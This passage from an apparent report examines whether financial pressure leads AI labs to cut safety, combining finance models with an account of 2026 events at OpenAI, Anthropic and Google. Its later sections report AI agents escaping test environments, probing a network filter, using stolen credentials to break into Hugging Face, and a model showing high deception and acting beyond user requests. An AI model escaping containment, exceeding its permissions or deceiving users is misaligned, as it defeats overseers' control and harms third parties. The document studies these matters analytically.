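| OpenAI | Yes, heavily | Beginning to have trouble raising it | No sign of it | A failed funding round, or a poor share offering in 2027 |
| Anthropic | Slightly | No | No | Customers cutting back after its computing bills have risen |
| xAI | Unclear | Not while SpaceX supports it | Unlikely | Anthropic ending its contract in 2027 |
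| Google and Meta | No | No | No | A decision by the parent to spend less on AI |

OpenAI's financial position could change within months. It burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Huxiu, so its forecast of burning $45 billion for the year implies an average of nearly $14 billion in each remaining quarter. It plans to sell shares to the public in the first half of 2027. If it had to postpone the sale, it would depend on private investors, who were already hesitating to provide $20 billion.

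Anthropic has much longer to adjust. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level and its yearly commitments doubled to about $140 billion, it would fall short by about $72 billion a year before paying its staff. At that rate, its $250 billion would last roughly three and a half years. But investors would notice the shortfall and might refuse to provide more money long before the cash ran out.

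Dina reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to borrow in the debt markets to pay for growth. At present, a lab that lost its investors' confidence could rent less computing power where its contracts allowed. If it also had bonds to repay, cutting back would not reduce that debt, and the lab could go from a cash shortage to default much faster.

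## Does the theory apply to a lab funded by shareholders?

In its original form, the theory doesn't apply to a lab without debt, because such a lab has no lenders to bear its losses. But other features of a lab's funding can give its founders or owners a similar reason to gamble, and some of these features affect rich labs as much as poor ones.

If the firm with assets of 100 and debts of 120 had no debt, leaving the assets alone would be worth 100 to its owners. The gamble, with a 30% chance of paying 200 and a 70% chance of paying 20, would be worth only 74, so they would refuse it. Debt overhang would also disappear, because owners who paid 10 for a project that returns 25 would keep the whole 25.

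The judgment-proof problem remains, because a firm can be unable to pay its victims whether or not it has debt.

### Preferred shares

Young companies often raise money from venture capital funds, which buy preferred shares, while the founders and early staff hold ordinary ones. If the company closes or is sold, the preferred shareholders can collect a fixed sum before the ordinary shareholders receive anything. They can also give up this right, called the liquidation preference, and convert their shares into ordinary ones. *Don't Go Chasing Waterfalls* (Sanga and Talley, 2023) points out that the preference works like a debt.

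Suppose the investors can either collect the first 100 or convert their shares into half of the company. A buyer offers 100, but the board could refuse and take the gamble.

| | Founders | Investors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell for 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gamble and win | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Gamble and lose | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Gamble, on average | 30 | 44 | 74 |

The founders prefer the gamble even though the company has no debt. The gamble costs the investors 56 on average. The founders gain 30 of that, and the other 26 is lost.

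At a more successful company, the founders can be more cautious than the investors. Suppose the buyer offers 200, so that each side would get 100. If they wait a year, the company will be worth either 320 or 100, with equal probability, which is 210 on average. The investors would get 160 or 100, and the founders 160 or nothing. Waiting is worth 130 on average to the investors but only 80 to the founders, so the investors want to wait and the founders want to sell. The investors would still want to wait if the better outcome were only 280, even though the company would then be worth 190 on average, less than the buyer's offer.

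Delaware courts generally expect directors to put ordinary shareholders first in these disputes, although they have upheld some decisions that favoured investors. In the example with the offer of 100, that rule supports the founders' gamble. Sanga and Talley conclude that it would work better for directors to put preferred shareholders first and for founders to be able to claim damages for what they lost.

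Liquidation preferences matter most when a company's value has fallen close to the amount its preferred investors are entitled to collect before ordinary shareholders. If OpenAI's investors had preferences totalling $200 billion, its value would have to fall 84% from $1.25 trillion before a sale left ordinary shareholders with nothing. The share classes on the cover of Anthropic's registration statement are all common stock. So this problem is more likely at a smaller lab that raised money at a high valuation and then fell behind.

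### Funding that depends on a target

Investors often provide money in stages and decide before each stage whether to continue. A lab that must meet a target to get more money can have a reason to rush, even if it has only one class of shares.

Suppose a lab will be worth 100 if its next launch succeeds and must close if it fails. A careful launch has a 20% chance of success. A rushed launch has a 40% chance, but carries a separate 5% risk of an accident that ruins the lab. The careful launch is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20, and the rushed one is worth 0.95 × 0.4 × 100 = 38, so the lab rushes.

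A lab with secure funding might already be worth 100. If rushing would add only 2 to its value, a rushed launch with a 5% risk of ruin would be worth 0.95 × 102, or about 97, so the lab wouldn't rush. It would accept at most a 2% risk of ruin. The lab that must succeed or close would accept any risk up to 50%, because it would probably close anyway.

This differs from gambling for resurrection because rushing is the better bet for the lab's owners as a whole. None of them has a reason to stop it, whereas a bank that stood to lose its loan would have one. The people who need protection are outside the company. If the accident would do 1,000 of harm to the public, rushing adds 18 to the lab's value but raises the public's average loss by 50.

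The result assumes that funding stops completely when the lab misses its target. Some of the money Google has promised Anthropic depends on revenue targets, but Anthropic could miss them and still have enough cash to continue. OpenAI would be closer to the example if it ran low on cash and investors would fund a new round only after one successful launch.

### Founders who could do something else

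Start-up founders have a rule of thumb that a company that will run out of money before it breaks even should take bets with a wide range of outcomes, because its present course leads to closure. A company that can support itself should not stake much of its value on one bet, even if the bet is good on average. A favourite example of the first case is Fred Smith, who gambled FedEx's last $5,000 in Las Vegas.

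*Risk Taking by Entrepreneurs* (Vereshchagina and Hopenhayn, 2009) formally models a similar idea. Its entrepreneurs invest their own money, cannot borrow, and can quit to do something else, such as take a job. They dislike risk, and every project they can choose has the same average return, but the poorer entrepreneurs are still more likely to choose a risky one.

This is because quitting limits how bad failure can be. The table gives made-up values for a founder who will soon choose between the business and a job.

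| Founder's cash | Value of taking the job | Value of staying in business | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | Job |
| 10 | 60 | 50 | Job |
| 20 | 70 | 100 | Business |
| 40 | 90 | 140 | Business |

A founder with 10 in cash can keep it and take the job, for a total of 60. Betting the 10 on a coin toss leads to either the job with no cash, worth 50, or the business with 20 in cash, worth 100. The average is 75, so the founder bets. A founder with 20 in cash already has a business worth 100. Betting all 20 on a coin toss would lead to either 50 or 140. The average is 95, so this founder declines.

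In the 2003 working-paper version of *Risk taking by entrepreneurs*, Hopenhayn and Vereshchagina found that once entrepreneurs are rich enough, they choose safe projects from then on. The 2009 version adds that impatience strengthens the incentive to take risks.

Almeida and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, firms that expect trouble raising money choose safer projects, because they have a good investment to make next year and want to protect the cash they will need for it. The founder in the table, by contrast, has too little cash to make staying worthwhile. The same AI lab could fit both descriptions at different times, being careful while it still hopes to fund its next AI model and becoming reckless once it can't.

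The model fits a founder who owns the whole business better than a lab with many shareholders, and it leaves out harm to anyone other than the founder. But people who run leading AI labs probably have unusually good alternatives if their lab fails, and in the model, a founder with a good alternative loses less by failing.

### Do computing contracts work like debt?

Kahn notes that Anthropic must pay for much of its computing power whether or not it uses it. A contract like that becomes like debt if the computing power turns out to be worth less than the lab must pay. It isn't like debt when the lab signs it, because the lab expects the computing power to be worth as much as its payments.

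Suppose a lab has 100 in cash and must pay 120 for next year's computing power.

| What the lab earns from the computing power | Left for the owners | Supplier's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 130 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 |

The lab in the bottom row is in the same position as the firm with assets of 100 and debts of 120, except that it owes the supplier instead of lenders. This burden grows as the business weakens, unlike the liability on Anthropic's convertible notes.

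Contracts that the lab can leave cheaply don't have this effect. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments as conditional or terminable. Some depend on a supplier first getting financing, buildings or permits. Only about $4.3 billion of the total is expected to come due by the end of September 2027, so the right to cancel would do little to reduce Anthropic's bills before then.

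Fixed contracts can also push a solvent lab to hurry. Anthropic warns in its registration statement that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. A lab in that position has a reason to release its next product sooner, even when it is far from the point where its suppliers are likely to lose money.

### Investors who want a few huge wins

Venture capital funds have a reason to encourage risk even at companies with plenty of cash, because most of a fund's profit comes from one or two companies that grow at least tenfold (Broughman and Wansley, 2023, *Risk-Seeking Governance*).

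Suppose a founder can choose between a steady plan worth 100 and a risky one with a 5% chance of being worth 3,000 and a 95% chance of being worth nothing. The risky plan is worth 150 on average, but it will probably leave the founder with nothing, so the founder may prefer the steady one. A fund with stakes in 50 such companies prefers the risky plan because it is worth more on average and, if the companies' results are independent, there is only about an 8% chance that none of them succeeds.

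Broughman and Wansley argue that funds overcome the founder's reluctance to gamble through an unspoken bargain. The founder takes the risk, and in return the funds let them sell some shares early, keep their job when the company struggles, and find a comfortable position elsewhere if it fails. Their examples of risky strategies include releasing unfinished products and neglecting legal compliance, which expose other people to part of the risk without compensating them.

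A diversified investor would still refuse the gamble worth 74, because holding 50 stakes in bad bets only makes a loss more certain. Such an investor wants risks that pay on average. The fund's managers may want more risk than that, since they typically share in its profits only after its investors have got their money back. Liquidation preferences also encourage founders to take more risk, by leaving them little from a modest sale but a large share of a big success.

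Examples such as Uber and WeWork support this theory, but Broughman and Wansley don't measure how much extra risk the bargain causes. The theory may also fit the largest labs less well than young start-ups. A pension fund that owns shares across the whole stock market would lose a lot if an AI accident damaged many other companies, so it has a reason to want caution that a technology fund lacks.

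### Racing without money trouble

Labs can also cut safety because they fear losing to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this without including cash or debt. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster.

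If teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the most risk. In a race between two teams that each see the other's victory as being as bad as a disaster, the formula is

safety = capability / 2, up to a maximum of 1

A team with a capability of 0.5 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster if it wins, while a team with a capability of 1.5 accepts a 25% chance. But the more capable team always wins in this model, so a weak team's low safety level can lead to disaster only when its rivals are even weaker.

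When teams can see one another's capabilities, the danger comes from the leader instead. With the same degree of rivalry, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to 1. A leader ahead by only 0.2 accepts an 80% chance of disaster, however rich it is. If a shortage of cash slowed its rival and the lead grew to 0.6, that chance would fall to 40%. One lab's financial distress could therefore make another lab more careful.

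*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) adds money to the race model by having developers buy computing power, which they divide between performance and safety. A developer with a large enough advantage can win while remaining very safe, so giving computing power to one developer can sometimes make the race safer.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence on how people behave in such races. In the experiment, 338 participants played a repeated two-player game. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away, but raised the risk of a setback if they won. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to choose it more often than those who were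 ahead.

The effect of falling behind is uncertain. It was statistically significant in one of the main models (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), and winners made more unsafe choices on average than losers. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it only after the data did not support their preregistered predictions. The game also held the competition fixed and gave nobody a budget, so it can't separate fear of losing from fear of running out of money.

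*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes a much larger claim about competition. In its model, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A rule that limited all three equally would stretch this to 69 months. If racing carried a 75% chance of catastrophe, the common rule would lower that risk, and removing the contest for commercial leadership before the other causes of the gap would achieve over 90% of the reduction. If racing carried a 25% chance, it would achieve 69%. Averaging over the order in which the model removes the causes lowers these shares to 65% and 44%, respectively.

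These figures don't show that competition matters more than cash. Gan assumed that racing labs devote half their computing power to making models more capable, then calculated how strong competition had to be to explain that share. No lab in the model can run out of money, so if real labs hurry partly because they need revenue, the estimated strength of competition would include the effect of that need.

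Even firms that care only about profit do not always race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally advanced firms both pause when their technology is only somewhat ahead of what is safe, and race when it is further ahead. The point at which they switch to racing depends partly on how much weight they give to future profits. This is one way money trouble could affect a race, since owners who may lose their lab next year have less reason to care about later profits.

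### When computing power is scarcer than cash

A lab with over $100 billion in the bank can still be short of chips, which is why Anthropic paid extra for short-term capacity in 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that Anthropic treats its computing power as one pool for research, customers and internal use, and that demand has historically exceeded supply. When it does, extra computing power for safety research must be taken from paying customers or from research on stronger models.

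Taking computing power from customers can be expensive. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers in the first half of 2026 and earned $16.3 billion in revenue, or about $6.80 for every dollar spent. At that average rate, moving $1 million of computing power from customers to safety research would cost nearly $7 million in sales. The cost may be lower, because the lab would presumably turn away its least valuable business first.

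Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing power and infrastructure for developing future models. Moving some of that money to safety would lose the lab few sales immediately but could slow it in the race with other labs, and even a rich lab may refuse for that reason alone.

Losing customers could make it cheaper for a lab to provide chips for safety research. A lab with fixed contracts and too few customers would have idle chips, and could give some to safety researchers without losing sales. It would still have to pay the researchers, so a lab desperate for cash might dismiss them and leave the chips unused, or try to rent the chips out.

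### Staff, founders and the board

Shareholders can't develop a model without researchers, who can often move to a rival. A lab that cut safety might lose the people it most needs, but only if they know about the cut and care enough to leave. This restraint may also weaken in a crisis. Staff who hold shares in a failing company have less reason to stay, and once the people most worried about safety have left, managers face fewer objections.

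Founders with secure control can refuse a gamble that outside shareholders want. Gormley and Matsa found that managers became more cautious when laws protected them from hostile takeovers. At Anthropic, a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of some directors. Those votes protect the founders from an investor revolt but don't make them cautious. Broughman and Wansley see control as part of what investors give founders in return for taking risks.

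Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors who delayed a profitable launch for safety reasons would therefore have a good legal defence. The duty is much less likely to force them to delay, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

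A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. This should make the board less willing to endanger the public to save the shareholders' investment. But Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he doubts that it is set up to focus on AI safety. Employees who hold shares would also lose money if the company failed, so their interests in a crisis may be close to those of other shareholders.

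Mowshowitz also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will not unilaterally slow its development of stronger models. A board that doesn't answer to investors may resist their pressure, but it can still believe the lab has to keep up with its rivals.

### Selling the lab

A struggling lab may be able to sell itself to a larger company instead of gambling. In the example where the lab must succeed or close, suppose a buyer would pay 30 for it after a failed launch, provided there was no accident. The careful launch is then worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 44. The rushed launch is worth more, at 0.95 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 30), or about 55.

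Rushing still has an advantage of 11, down from 18. The lab would prefer to be careful only if the buyer offered at least about 78. A sale protects safety best when the lab is still worth nearly as much to a buyer as it would be after a success, which means selling early.

The effect of a possible sale on safety depends partly on who would receive the money and the jobs. Founders who expect a senior position at the buyer even after an accident have little to fear from rushing, but they have a reason to avoid an accident if it would make the buyer withdraw. A sale also lets the buyer decide about safety, and the buyer may have more to lose in court but may be racing too.

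### Would a poorer lab be less dangerous?

Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, so a lab that runs out of money may stop building more dangerous models. In a discussion of *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (Remmelt, 2025), one reply described a possible spiral in which slower progress drives investors away, labs cut costs, and progress slows further. Another, by Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that labs can cut spending on training and research at short notice.

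Whether this makes the lab safer depends on what else it cuts. In Gan's race model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk from every later model, and half of this learning happens even without dedicated safety research. The table applies Gan's formulas to a lab that moves computing power from research to customers while its total supply grows as before. The monthly risk is the risk from running the final model.

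| | Months to reach the final model | Monthly risk (full speed = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 | 1 |
| Halves capability and safety research | 22 | 0.9 |
| Halves capability research, ends dedicated safety research | 22 | 1.8 |

Halving capability research delays the final model by only four months, because the supply of computing power keeps growing. If the lab also halves safety research, the extra time slightly more than makes up for the lost work. But if it closes its safety team instead, the final model is nearly twice as risky as it would have been at full speed. The finance theory gives reasons to expect the lab to cut safety research more than capability research.

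The figures depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet. A lab in serious distress could also lose its supply of new chips and never reach the final model. That might reduce the danger more than any cut to its safety team would increase it.

Remmelt worried that a crash across the industry would leave a large stock of cheap chips, which researchers could use for years to try new kinds of AI. If a single lab failed, another lab could hire its staff and carry on its work. So the failure of one lab might slow AI development much less than it slowed that lab's own work.

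### Would the government rescue a failing lab?

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could provide a "backstop" for investments in AI infrastructure. Friar withdrew the suggestion after a public outcry. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. Weeks later, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of US economic growth and that a reversal could cause a recession.

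*No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, treats these remarks as early signs of a campaign for a bailout. It argues that AI companies are not vital to the economy, that their failure would not spread the way a bank's can, and that rescuing them would encourage more reckless bets. But the remarks can be read differently, since a finance chief may ask for a guarantee simply because it would make borrowing cheaper.

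How a rescue affects risk-taking depends on who gets the money. In the earlier example, the debt-free firm's owners refused the gamble because it was worth 74 and doing nothing was worth 100. If the government would step in after a failure and leave the owners with 70 instead of 20, the gamble would be worth 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 70 = 109 to them. They would take it, and taxpayers would bear losses as lenders do in the original theory. Any rescue that left the owners with more than about 57 would make the gamble worth taking.

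If the government took over the failed firm and gave its owners nothing, the gamble would be worth only 60 to them, less than with no rescue. Guaranteeing the debts of a data-centre developer would help a lab's shareholders only indirectly. The developer's lenders would expect to get their money back, so they would worry less about whether the lab could pay its bills, much as insured depositors ignored the risks at savings banks. Labs could then sign larger contracts on easier terms.

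Lenders did not appear to be counting on a rescue in late 2026. They paid record prices for insurance against an Oracle default and wanted SoftBank's guarantee on a loan backed by OpenAI shares. They would have had less reason to do either if they had been counting on a rescue.

A rescue is also more likely if many companies fail together. If only one lab fails, its customers can move to a rival, so the government can more easily let it close. If several labs and their suppliers were close to default at once, officials would face the recession threat that Sacks described. A company that expected this might think it safer to make the same large bets as its rivals than to be cautious alone.

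## Have labs short of cash given up safety?

The public record contains no clear case of a leading AI lab giving up safety because it was running out of money. Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause training when investors were eager to fund it, and OpenAI held back a new model during a difficult fundraising round. These two events are roughly the opposite of what the finance theory predicts, but they are weak evidence because there are only a handful of leading labs, the labs don't publish their safety budgets, and each event had several possible causes.

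### What each explanation predicts

The finance theory and a simple race both predict that labs will cut safety. They differ over which labs will do it and when.

| | If money trouble is the cause | If a race is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| When safety falls | After a lab's funding gets worse | When rivals are close, however much cash the lab has |
| Which labs cut | Poorer labs cut more | Rich and poor labs both cut |
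| What goes first | Work that outsiders can't see or that pays off late | Whatever slows the next model |
| What happens to a strong model with unsolved safety problems | The lab sells it anyway, because it needs the revenue | The lab may keep it and use it for research |
| What happens when new money arrives | Safety recovers | Little changes |

The kind of work a lab cuts first is the weakest of these tests, because a racing lab may also cut alignment research to free computing power for the next model. We can learn more from timing and from differences between labs.

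Suppose two similar labs each devote 10% of their computing power to safety. A rival then releases a much better model, and one of the two labs also loses its investors. The well-funded lab cuts its share to 7%, and the other cuts to 4%. If the rival puts equal pressure on both,

effect of money trouble = (10 − 4) − (10 − 7) = 3 points

and competition explains the other 3. If both labs had cut to 7%, money trouble would explain nothing.

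No published study appears to have compared AI labs' safety spending with their finances. The nearest evidence is the research on injuries, recalls and pollution at ordinary companies. For AI labs, we have to rely on what outsiders can see, such as pauses, delayed releases, dismissals and changes of policy.

### OpenAI's difficult autumn

OpenAI is the best case for studying one lab over time because raising money became harder for it within a single year. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, but in late October it had to lower both the valuation and the target of its next round. Some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). The company was still having trouble closing the round on 2 December, according to *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*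 (Kitson, 2026).

| 2026 | Fundraising | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| July | | OpenAI halts development after its agents break into another company |
| August | | It moves resources towards safety |
| September | It seeks $30 billion | It releases GPT-6 Astra, pauses training again and holds back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October | It cuts the valuation and then the target | It confirms that it has dismissed three safety researchers |
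| November | It receives $11 billion | It says new safety requirements could slow releases |

OpenAI had more delays as the year went on, following a series of accidents. We would expect fewer if money trouble were driving its decisions. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that by August the company had paused its most advanced training and shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the change to early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

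Another agent escaped a closed test environment on 20 September. It was supposed to be searching for information there, but it found a gap in the network filter and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its newest models and decided never to restart the training run involved. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted in Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

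These pauses are weak evidence that OpenAI was willing to lose money for safety, because ChatGPT and its other public services kept running as normal. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A training pause could even have helped the company's cash flow if it used the freed chips to serve more customers.

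Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, when investors were deciding whether to commit. On 28 September it announced that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that tests had found high levels of deception and that the model tended to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. A company gambling for resurrection would have released it anyway.

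There are less flattering reasons for the delay, though. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so customers had a recent model to pay for. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when technology companies were under pressure to answer for how their models behaved. Another escaped agent might have scared off the investors OpenAI was trying to attract. In Evans and Gilpatric's terms, an accident may have looked like a more immediate threat to the company than running out of cash, and owners in that position take more care.

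So the delay is evidence against the claim that a lab will always put revenue first when it needs money, but we can't tell from it whether a richer OpenAI would have waited longer.

The period is also very short, because investors' reluctance became public in late October, about six weeks before the latest evidence. Cuts to long-term research could take years to have a visible effect. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that OpenAI said in November it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. That statement will be more credible if OpenAI postpones a product it needs to sell before its planned share offering in 2027.

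### Three dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, looks more like what the theory predicts. The company said on 9 October that it had fired them for a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak says the reason given was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an AI-testing nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and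 the researchers' letter says Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything. ABC News quotes Balesni's belief that OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI has not said which information the three mishandled, so outsiders can't judge who is right. But even if the researchers' account is correct, a shortage of cash is an unlikely motive. Three salaries are trivial for a company that expected to burn $45 billion in the year, and the dismissals came before OpenAI cut its valuation. Even a rich company might want to control what an outside evaluator learns because it fears bad publicity, regulation or losing secrets to a rival.

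The dismissals could still affect safety far beyond the loss of three people. The researchers said they feared colleagues would now be less willing to disagree openly. If they are right, OpenAI's safety spending could stay the same while its safety work became less useful.

### Long-term research when money was easy

OpenAI had already cut long-term safety work at a time when it had little trouble raising money. In July 2023 it created a "superalignment" team to study how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products.

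Five months later, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion, so difficulty raising money probably doesn't explain what happened to the team. A shortage of chips is a better explanation, since OpenAI could use the same chips to train new models or serve customers. OpenAI cut long-term work first, as the finance theory predicts a distressed firm would, even though it was not in financial trouble.

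### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, committed the company to stopping the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed that commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts many of the strictest safeguards in the second group. Anthropic still says it will publish regular reports on the risks from its models and a list of safety goals. It would consider a delay if it were ahead of its rivals and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

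Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. Governments had been slow to act, and the company doubted that it or any other single company could achieve the strongest protections without help.

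None of these reasons is about money, which Anthropic could raise easily. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reports that investors valued the company at $380 billion in February and at $965 billion in May, when it raised $65 billion. Anthropic could easily afford to wait but gave up its promise to do so, and its explanation closely resembles the models in which labs cut safety because they are racing.

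However, a company has good reason to blame its rivals rather than admit that it wants the revenue. Anthropic's easy fundraising also depended on staying in the race. If it had begun a year-long pause in training in February, investors might not have put in $65 billion in May. When a lab's funding depends on staying in the race, its fear of losing the race is nearly the same as its fear of losing investors. Such a lab can have plenty of cash and still be unable to afford a pause, because pausing would end the conditions that brought in the cash.

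A lab can withdraw a promise without cutting safety spending. After Claude models broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, froze some of its training environments and paused non-essential training, according to Beijing Business Today. A spokesperson told Axios that the company had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

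Anthropic and OpenAI therefore responded in similar ways to similar accidents, even though Anthropic was in a much stronger financial position. If money mattered a lot, we might expect OpenAI to have done less. But the accidents were not identical, and OpenAI has not published a staffing figure to compare with Anthropic's 150 engineers. It may have done less in ways outsiders can't see.

### A lab with a profitable parent

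Google DeepMind belongs to a company that made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, but it still fell behind on one safety promise. In 2023, Google told the US government that it would publish safety reports on significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the report about three weeks later. Outside experts complained that the report left out important details.

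Google said that it had tested the model for safety and had considered the first release experimental. If that is true, only the report was late. Publishing a report costs Google almost nothing, so a lack of money cannot explain the delay. Google may have hurried to release the model to keep up with rivals, or it may just have been careless.

### What Anthropic told investors

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's registration statement cover risk factors. Anthropic says there that its success depends largely on developing the best models, and that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reads this as a sign that the company's commercial aims could increasingly conflict with its safety commitments.

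Safety work may also become less reliable even if spending isn't cut. Anthropic uses its own models to write most of its code and for a growing share of its research, including safety research. In the filing, it warns that a misaligned model could undermine that work. It adds that models have become better at hiding their aims, so it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also quotes Anthropic describing the judgment-proof problem when it warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

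We shouldn't infer much from any of these warnings, because a company selling shares lists everything that could go wrong, partly so that investors can't later sue it for hiding a risk. The statement that abilities may advance faster than safety measures doesn't mean the company plans to let that happen.

But a company selling shares also wants to look like a good investment. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down alone. Its central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do so.

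The filing also describes how financial trouble could come suddenly. If Anthropic fails to meet certain obligations, other contracts could also go into default. Suppose a lab misses a $1 billion payment on leased chips, and this gives its other creditors the right to demand $20 billion immediately. The lab might have raised the $1 billion in a few months, but it now needs $21 billion at once. The original theory would then apply, because the lab would have large debts it couldn't pay.

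Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation would then face its first real test. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts think the company has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, so this legal form can't explain any difference between the two labs.

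### "We can't slow down alone"

In the autumn of 2026, people at both labs said that competition prevented them from slowing down safely. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at maximum speed for much longer. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and racing towards AI that could improve itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger but said the company was trying its best.

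The US government was discouraging a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying America couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

These statements are evidence that people inside the labs see a race. They are weaker evidence that a lab cannot slow down alone, because OpenAI had just done so twice. But its pauses were short, and it kept selling its existing products. A year-long pause would be a much harder test. Critics also doubt that the labs want outside limits as much as they say. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

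Some staff also offered a simpler explanation, telling Axios in November that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. A company can do that without being short of money or behind in a race. For example, some companies in Caskey and Ozel's study seem to have cut workplace safety to meet profit forecasts.

Both labs have unreleased models that are far more powerful than anything they sell, and their staff have debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would be very expensive for a lab desperate for revenue, but it might appeal to a racing lab because the models could help its researchers build the next ones. The debate suggests that neither lab is desperate yet, though labs normally have some unreleased models. Keeping a model internal also leaves some of the danger in place. Anthropic's spokesperson said it "doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models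 were behind the Hugging Face break-in.

### Stability AI and Inflection

Two smaller AI companies had to find a way out of financial trouble in 2024. They are useful examples of what a struggling AI company does, though neither was developing the most dangerous kind of AI.

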